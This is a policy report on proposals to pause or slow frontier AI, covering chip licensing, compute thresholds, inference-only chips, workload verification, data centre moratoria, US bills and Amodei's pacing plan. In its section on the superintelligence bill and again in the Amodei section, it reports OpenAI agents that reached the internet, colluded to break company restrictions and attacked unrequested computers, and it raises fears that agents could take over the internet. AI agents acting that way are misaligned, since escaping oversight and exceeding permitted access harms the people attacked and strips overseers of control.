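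2. Each circuit generates a random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each number with a secret key. An old licence won't work again, because the next number will be different.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with each operation. At zero, it blocks the operation again.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so the authority doesn't need to find it or send it a signal to shut it down. A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Petrie calculates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Nobody has manufactured the design, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power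 use or disturb its voltage.

It would also do nothing about chips already in use. Ansari estimates that the most important controls inside the chip would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Scher and colleagues, however, think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years once a secure mechanism existed and governments knew where the chips were.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, is even more optimistic. Aguirre argues that current chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of these controls. That may be enough to regulate companies that broadly comply. Ansari's caution seems better founded when the chips are in the physical possession of a government with its own chip engineers.

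Ansari concludes that the tools an international treaty needs most are the least developed. MIRI's draft partly allows for this by requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The ban could start with inspectors, cameras, power meters and slow cables, but more chips might have to stay off until better tools were available. Military data centres would be the hardest case, because the draft would admit fewer foreign inspectors to them and rely more on automatic checks, most of which don't work yet.

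### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in several plans side by side. The last column covers how fast the hardware may compute, regardless of how much computation it does in total.

| Plan | Training banned above | Approval, licence or reporting above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
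| Compute Pause Button | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, regulation above 10¹⁷ |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, regulation above 10¹⁸ |

The limit for the Compute Pause Button is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a starting point that regulatory proposals often cite, and they want an expert panel to revise it. Whenever a model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel could lower the limit accordingly.

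The two limits differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. His cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. Below it, developers would face licensing and strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Scher and colleagues don't think regulators could recognise a safe system, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set their limit below the frontier, where experience suggests models are not dangerous.

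*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off. A limit above the frontier lets developers create models with abilities nobody can foresee, and a limit at the frontier may already allow dangerous ones. A limit below the frontier (about 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2025) is the most cautious but may burden harmless work.

The plans also differ in how they allow for gains in training efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can achieve today. A government therefore has to set a low limit at the start unless it expects to revise the limit often.

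Some of the difference comes from how computation is counted. An appendix to Keep the Future Human counts all the computation behind a model's answer, including preparing the data, training the model and producing the answer. If other AI models generated some of the data, their computation counts too. A model could therefore reach 10²⁷ FLOP under these rules even if its training run used considerably less.

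The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may matter more than its cap on total training compute. If the speed limit applies to whole training clusters, a cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. In six months it would reach only about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the practical gap between this plan and MIRI's is closer to a hundredfold.

Earlier proposals varied even more. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because the vast majority of AI development used far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Miotti co-wrote the proposal for 10²¹ and later led *A Narrow Path*, which proposed a limit a million times higher. Nobody has measured the point at which training becomes dangerous, and the proposed limits mostly reflect how much risk the planners would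 accept and what other safeguards they expect.

### What the plan would cost, and whether it would still work

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their plan. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They answer that superintelligence, even if someone managed to control it, would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They compare the plan with an unchecked race, so their answer will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

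They also believe that the plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today". They made this claim in November 2025, assuming that no existing model could cause a catastrophe merely by running or do much of the work of AI research. If one could, governments would have to control inference too. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence.

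That judgement is out of date, because AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. A ban on large training runs would still prevent the biggest jumps in capability, but anyone willing to break the research rules could use these models to look for better training methods. The plan is no longer sufficient without controls on inference, and the draft doesn't work out how those would operate.

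Such controls would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do as well as whether a new model was in training. AI companies already scan users' requests for signs of weapons work, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this is and think reliable monitoring might prove impossible as models improve. The companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and run these models in large data centres, so governments could at least restrict them or order the companies to switch them off.

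Open models are harder to control. Two eight-chip servers can run one of the largest, so a cluster of exactly the permitted size could run it with no inspector present, and the draft doesn't limit the number of such clusters. Their owners could also improve the models with further training, which Ansari notes typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, that is up to 5 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in about three months. The owner would need approval above 10²² FLOP, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice an undeclared training run.

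MIRI's draft allows the limits to change. The head of the coalition's technical body could tighten them immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the tighter limits after that. MIRI's May 2026 summary left the limits unchanged, although half a year of improvements in training methods had already reduced the safety margin.

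## The case for chips that can run AI but not train it

Today's AI chips can both train and run models, so MIRI's draft treaty needs inspectors who can tell which of the two a chip is doing. In a November 2026 Fortune article, Krueger proposes changing the chips instead. He and a team of 26 researchers have written a paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and make inference-only chips, which can do nothing except run approved models.

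Anyone who gets hold of a current AI chip can use it to train a new model. Krueger argues that an inference-only chip would be useless for this, even if somebody stole it, seized it or smuggled it abroad. Governments would also replace existing AI chips with inference-only ones, so a state that wanted to keep training models in secret would have to hide many old chips or make more of them. Krueger expects governments to find nearly all the old chips and thinks secret manufacturing would be extremely difficult.

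He says all this is possible without trusting China or wrecking the American economy. People could keep using approved models and chip companies would still have something to sell, so the plan should cost much less than the dismantling he proposed in April. But owners would have to give up their existing chips, and investors who had paid for ever more capable models wouldn't get them.

The plan depends on whether engineers can build a chip that runs a model well but can't train one.

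### What training needs and inference doesn't

Imagine a model with a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2. Given an input of 3, it produces 6. That multiplication is all that inference involves. If the right answer was 9, training continues as follows:

1. Measure the error. The output is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9.
2. Work out how the error depends on the weight. This is the backward pass. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, which means that a higher weight would reduce the error. The calculation uses the input again, so the chip must have stored it.
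3. Change the weight by a small fraction of the slope. With a fraction of 0.01, the weight rises from 2 to 2.18 and the output from 6 to 6.54.
4. Repeat with another example.

A large model has billions of weights arranged in layers. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). The backward pass used in training takes about four more. It works from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs the intermediate results from the forward calculation.

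Training also takes more memory than running a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, occupies 16 gigabytes if each weight is a 16-bit number. A common training method also stores a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 128 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results.

Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* notes that the chips in a training run must share their corrections to the model before each new step. For Llama 3.1 8B, each copy of the model might have to send 16 gigabytes of corrections per step. Copies that answer different users don't need to exchange data with each other, and a thousand-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

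Designers can't block training by leaving out the backward pass, because it consists of the same multiplications and additions as inference. A programmable chip that can do one can generally do the other. Reducing the memory wouldn't help much either, because inference needs it too. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) argues that mainstream AI chips have too little memory and far more arithmetic power than they need for generating text. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic power would be better at inference and could still train, though more slowly.

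Restricting the links between chips would be a more serious obstacle to training. Ansari describes a proposal called the Fixed Set, which would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips. The group could be large enough to run a big model but too small for frontier training. No chips have such limits yet, and the barrier is getting weaker, since start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

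The remaining option is to prevent the chip from updating the weights, which the manufacturer can do by building them into the circuit.

### A chip with the model built in

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has made a chip of this kind, the HC1. The Next Platform (2026) reported at its launch in February that the company had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on research and development. The HC1 combines read-only memory, whose contents the factory fixes permanently, with a small amount of fast rewritable memory. Taalas keeps the details secret, but according to GDG on Campus SSN, a student technology group, the read-only part holds the model's weights, and the rewritable part holds the conversation so far and any adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour.

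The HC1 runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, the chip measures 815 square millimetres, about the same as an H100's processor, and TSMC makes it on its 6-nanometre process, which is older than the H100's. Taalas claims a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times that of Nvidia's H200. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the lead over Nvidia's chips at about 48 times and the power consumption at about 200 watts. These speed comparisons overstate the HC1's advantage, because an Nvidia chip can serve many users at once and the gap in total output is smaller.

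AMD, one of Nvidia's main rivals, announced on 6 August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies reports that the companies didn't disclose the price and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, if regulators approved.

Other engineers are working on similar designs. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chip company Cambricon and other institutions, proposes building a language model's weights physically into a chip. China might be able to design its own inference-only chips, which would make the plan easier for it to accept. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a much smaller system for cameras, whose circuits make a decision beside the sensor and send the main computer 16 bytes per frame instead of the whole picture.

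The HC1 demonstrates the principle, but it doesn't show that the plan would work for the models people use most. The model it runs, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's leading models. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips. A standard wafer fits about sixty chips of this size, so each copy of the model would need about two wafers, or more to allow for defective chips. The chips would also need to be linked together.

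One large advantage of the design for governments is that the HC1 uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Governments could close the production lines that supply both to AI chips while chip factories went on making hardwired chips. Inspectors could also treat high-bandwidth memory around a new processor as a simple warning sign, because such a chip would probably not be inference-only.

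The adapters are a weakness because users can load new ones, so the chip's behaviour isn't completely fixed. Governments could require manufacturers to leave out adapter support or make chips that accept only approved adapters, but owners would then have fewer ways to correct a model's mistakes.

### Inference chips that could still train

The chip industry uses the word "inference" more loosely than Krueger does, applying it to any processor designed mainly to run models, even one that could also train them. Demand for these processors is growing, and OpenAI now has its own, Jalapeño. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*, reports that the company may later offer it more widely.

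Another example is Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that helps Nvidia's ordinary AI chips generate text quickly. According to Nvidia, the rack has 128 gigabytes of fast memory on the chips and can perform 315 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, one rack has as much peak arithmetic as about 160 H100s, which is ten times what MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. The rack's small memory makes it a poor choice for training a large model, but the memory is rewritable, so the weights can change.

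IBM's NorthPole chip is less suitable for training because it works with very low-precision numbers. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (Modha, 2025) describes a system of 288 NorthPole cards that performs 115 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers and uses only 30 kilowatts. A 4-bit number can take sixteen values, so the small changes made in training tend to be lost to rounding. In the example above, a chip that stored only whole numbers would round 2.18 back to 2, and the model would learn nothing. Low precision makes training harder but doesn't prevent it, because developers can keep a more precise copy of the weights on another machine.

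An agreement would have to define inference-only chips by what they physically cannot do. If it exempted every chip sold for inference, manufacturers could keep making chips that can do some training.

### Could AI still advance on inference-only chips?

Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so chips restricted to inference could still do it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore warns that restricting ordinary chips to inference might barely slow training, and judges the prototype checks of early 2026 too weak to prevent this.

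Hardwired chips would be less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Those attempts should come from the current version of the model, but a hardwired chip can run only the version built into it, which would be out of date after enough training. A developer could still use the chip's answers as examples for a new model, but would need ordinary chips to train it. Hardwired chips would therefore prevent training only if the ordinary chips were also removed.

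A more serious objection is that inference alone can make AI more capable. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate that the compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. That growth has since slowed, and developers have got better results by letting finished models do more computation on each problem. An inference-only chip makes this cheaper. At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 could produce a novel's length of text in under ten seconds. A model running at that speed could try many solutions to a problem and keep the best one.

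If governments approved a model that was good at AI research, many fast copies of it could look for ways to train a better model with less compute. They would still need hardware to test their ideas, and a shortage of training chips would slow them down. But small experiments can run on gaming cards, which Krueger's plan might leave in people's homes.

Governments could reduce this danger by approving only weaker models. A mistake would be hard to correct, because operators couldn't delete a hardwired model that turned out to help people make weapons, as they could in an ordinary data centre. Someone would have to destroy or disconnect every chip that contained it. A cautious government might therefore approve only models well below the frontier, and the public would lose some of the benefits that the plan is supposed to preserve.

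### Ageing models and the time needed for replacement

Hardwired chips are also a commercial risk, because a buyer could easily end up with expensive hardware that runs an outdated model. New leading models appear every few months, and Nexithon Technologies notes that any change to the model larger than an adapter requires a new chip.

A pause would largely remove this problem, because no better models would arrive. The approved model's knowledge would still go out of date, but users could include recent documents with their questions. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can also make a version of its chip for a new model in about two months instead of years, because it changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers.

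This flexibility makes enforcement harder. A factory that can switch from one approved model to another in two months could switch to an unapproved one just as quickly, and the two chips would be almost identical. Inspectors would have to check the patterns for the layers that hold the model and confirm that the factory used them. The unapproved chip still could not train anything, but it could run a dangerous model trained before the pause.

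Replacing the existing chips would take much longer. Ansari quotes the judgement that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the same difficulty about a different kind of chip, which could prove it was following the rules. Even if every new chip could do this, a significant share of the world's compute would remain outside the system for a substantial period.

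Even at the 2026 rate of production, replacing the whole stock would take nearly two years. It would take less time if governments didn't replace the chips now used for training, which they wouldn't need to do. But they would first need hardwired versions of much larger models than Llama 3.1 8B, and production might be slow to start.

Until the new chips arrived, governments would have to either switch off the old ones, which would interrupt the services the plan is meant to protect, or leave them on and find a way to check that nobody was using them for training.

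### Checking that ordinary chips do only inference

Researchers are developing such checks under the name inference-only verification. The chips remain programmable, and inspectors look for evidence that they are running only permitted models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one possible arrangement:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables record a digital fingerprint of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
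2. Inspectors later choose some of it at random. The operator has to produce it, and the fingerprint would reveal any changes.
3. A secure computer examines the sample, for instance by running the declared model again on the same questions and comparing the answers. Neither side has to take this computer on trust, because the design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to protect it.
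4. The inspectors receive only the result, in a form agreed beforehand, and learn nothing about the model's weights or its users' conversations.

Random samples make this practical, because inspectors don't have to repeat all the work. If 1% of the answers came from some other source, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

False answers are harder to recognise. The same model can give slightly different answers on different machines, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. As with reruns of training, inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared work by showing that the declared work accounted for nearly all of the chips' capacity or memory.

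Engineers have begun to test these ideas on real equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware company's pilot system, which combines cable monitoring with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. This should help with a problem in earlier tests, in which operators had no reason to cheat.

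Interest in the field has grown during 2026. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop in May on topics from physical sensors to mathematical proofs that a computation is correct, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for collectively slowing AI development.

The verification tools aren't ready for a treaty, however. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who claims no expertise in the field, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would later let them reopen. On this view, inference-only verification matters mainly because it would make a pause cheaper.

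AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for technical tools, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies and read their messages, code and computing records. That might work for known companies that let the inspectors in, but it would give rivals a close view of one another's secrets, which the tools are meant to prevent.

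Unlike a switch to hardwired chips, these checks work with existing hardware, and operators could change to a safer or more useful model without buying new chips. But a government that expelled the inspectors would still have chips that could train AI, whereas one with only hardwired chips would first have to obtain different hardware. Governments could use both, checking the old chips until hardwired replacements were available.

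Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns researchers and politicians against putting most of their effort into this approach. Interest in it is growing, Lui notes, and the AI 2040 plan would begin with inference-only checks and add verified training later. Lui doesn't dismiss the checks as useless or ask researchers to turn straight to training verification, which would confirm that each training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification arguably more technically demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

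Some of that training would be hard to give up. Hospitals may want new models for reading scans, and AI safety researchers often need to train small models to test their ideas. A hardwired pause could allow this work on ordinary chips kept at guarded sites. Inspectors would still need to verify the training there, but they would have far fewer chips to watch.

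## The case for smaller steps: building moratoria and limits on company compute

Replacing tens of millions of AI chips would take years and require several governments to cooperate. American politicians and AI companies have mostly proposed measures that a town, a country or a company could take by itself. Some would stop data centre construction, while others would leave the buildings and chips in place and limit what AI companies do with them.

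### Moratoria on data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the moratorium itself applies to buildings and equipment. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, receiving subsidies or going ahead without local consent.

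The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Local voters have moved faster. Data centres featured in 41 ballot measures in November 2026, and Krueger reports that 40 of them went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four towns there, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. All seven measures in Illinois also went against the industry.

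Some of these votes have no legal force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracks the measures, includes bans, power limits, zoning votes on particular sites and advisory questions. A ban can stop a developer within the town that passed it, but an advisory vote only shows officials what residents want.

Two successful candidates for governor also supported state moratoria, though their promises don't yet stop anyone from building. Krueger notes that Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott in Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium, and that Kelly Ayotte won re-election in New Hampshire after adopting the idea.

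Krueger thinks voters want a pause on AI itself, and cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favoured one. He adds that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American AI companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, despite competition from China. The ballot measures are weaker evidence for his view than the polls. Trapnell reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, and people can object to all of these without having an opinion on superintelligence. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, but that question was also about construction rather than AI itself.

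### What a building freeze would leave running

Existing chips could keep running during a freeze on construction. If SpaceX's Colossus 2 ran at a third of its peak speed for 90 days, it could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twelve times what 100,000 H100s could do in the same period and six times the cap Aguirre proposed.

However, a national freeze would slow the growth of compute. If the United States received 72% of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents added in 2026, the same share as since 2022, a freeze at the start of that year would have kept about 22 million out of American data centres. A freeze that began in January 2027 would come too late to stop most of them.

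Owners could get around a ban on new buildings by putting faster chips in old ones. Nvidia's A100 draws 400 watts and its newer B200 about 1,000, so four B200s use about as much power as ten A100s. With 8-bit numbers, the four B200s calculate almost three times as fast. Sanders's bill would ban upgrades to data centres and count server racks as part of them. But it doesn't define an upgrade, so owners might call replacing old chips a repair.

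Power limits have a similar weakness. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a 25-megawatt site could hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents. That is more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and a developer could build such a site in any of the Ohio towns that chose a power limit instead of a full ban.

Construction could also move elsewhere. A developer that one town turns away can try the next, and an American company can train its models on servers abroad. Sanders's bill would therefore ban exports of computing hardware for use in AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Towns and states cannot impose such a ban. Krueger concludes that a moratorium on data centres is not enough and that governments have to control the chips.

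### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill to restrict AI development directly. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and make companies pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

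This would go further than a building freeze because it would apply to work on existing chips. How much further depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes two kinds. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

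The first definition is much broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, because it includes systems that only match people. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain. If he is right, regulators might decide that the ban covered models already in use, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction. Casar also wants to ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. He said the bill would not pause all AI, but his and Sanders's summary gives no compute threshold at which the pause would begin.

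The sponsors' main evidence is a series of recent incidents. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors also argue that they are only asking companies to keep promises they have already made. OpenAI and Meta each said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer keep their systems safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

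Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Other advocates of AI regulation were less sure about it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) considered it unlikely to pass. Its chances have improved since the Democrats won in November. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda. But the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September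 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### What governments can already order

American officials have more power over data centres than over the training inside them. Towns and counties can refuse building permits or change their zoning rules, but Congress has never required companies to get approval before they train or release a model. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders and provide information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government can also block chip exports, though this doesn't limit what American companies train at home.

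The government may have gone further in June 2026. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) mentions in passing that the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, and Parekh doesn't say which law officials used or whether the companies agreed to cooperate. Even if Parekh is right, taking a model off the market stops customers from using it but doesn't necessarily stop the company from training the next one.

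The European Union has clearer powers over sales. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which place extra duties on the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can evaluate such a model, require its developer to reduce the risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a training run, especially one outside the EU.

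California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on chips. SB 53 doesn't let officials halt a training run. They could ask a court for an injunction under more general laws, such as the state's ban on unfair business practices, but they would first have to persuade a judge that the company had broken one of those laws.

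### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Some AI companies have themselves offered to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

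Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was OpenAI's July incident, in which the agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

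His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own staff. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei thought they would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

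Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the proposal. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

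*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time as a possible measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A shared measure could help companies agree on a rate of progress, but it doesn't slow development by itself.

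In November Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

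The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait. It had also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

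The delay affects Anthropic's position in the race more than the overall pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments while they wait, and other companies haven't stopped.

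The waiting periods would achieve more, but still less than Amodei hoped. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay can exceed one wait because each new generation of models has to wait. Each wait adds little delay because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

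In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

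### Auditing and capping research compute

A company can slow down more by giving its research fewer chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move most of that compute away from work that makes AI more capable. They would not have to switch off or remove any chips, and could use the freed capacity to serve customers or do safety research.

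An imaginary company illustrates the shift in compute from capability research to serving customers. At first it spends 66% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. After the shift, capability research gets 20% and serving customers gets 51%. The 66% includes a small amount of customer traffic that the company later uses as training data.

The audit has four stages, which Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe in detail:

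1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours used, the model and the data.
2. AI systems and human staff sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. They convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capability work.
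4. An outside auditor checks the figures and reports any discrepancies.

The sorting is difficult because research often serves two purposes. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capability research, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company could also hide research by mislabelling it or by running it on chips outside the audit.

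They don't think the basic audit could withstand a determined cheat. With stronger checks, they believe it could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capability research might actually be using 21%. They suggest that companies make the first disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in financial reports or under regulations with serious penalties for false statements.

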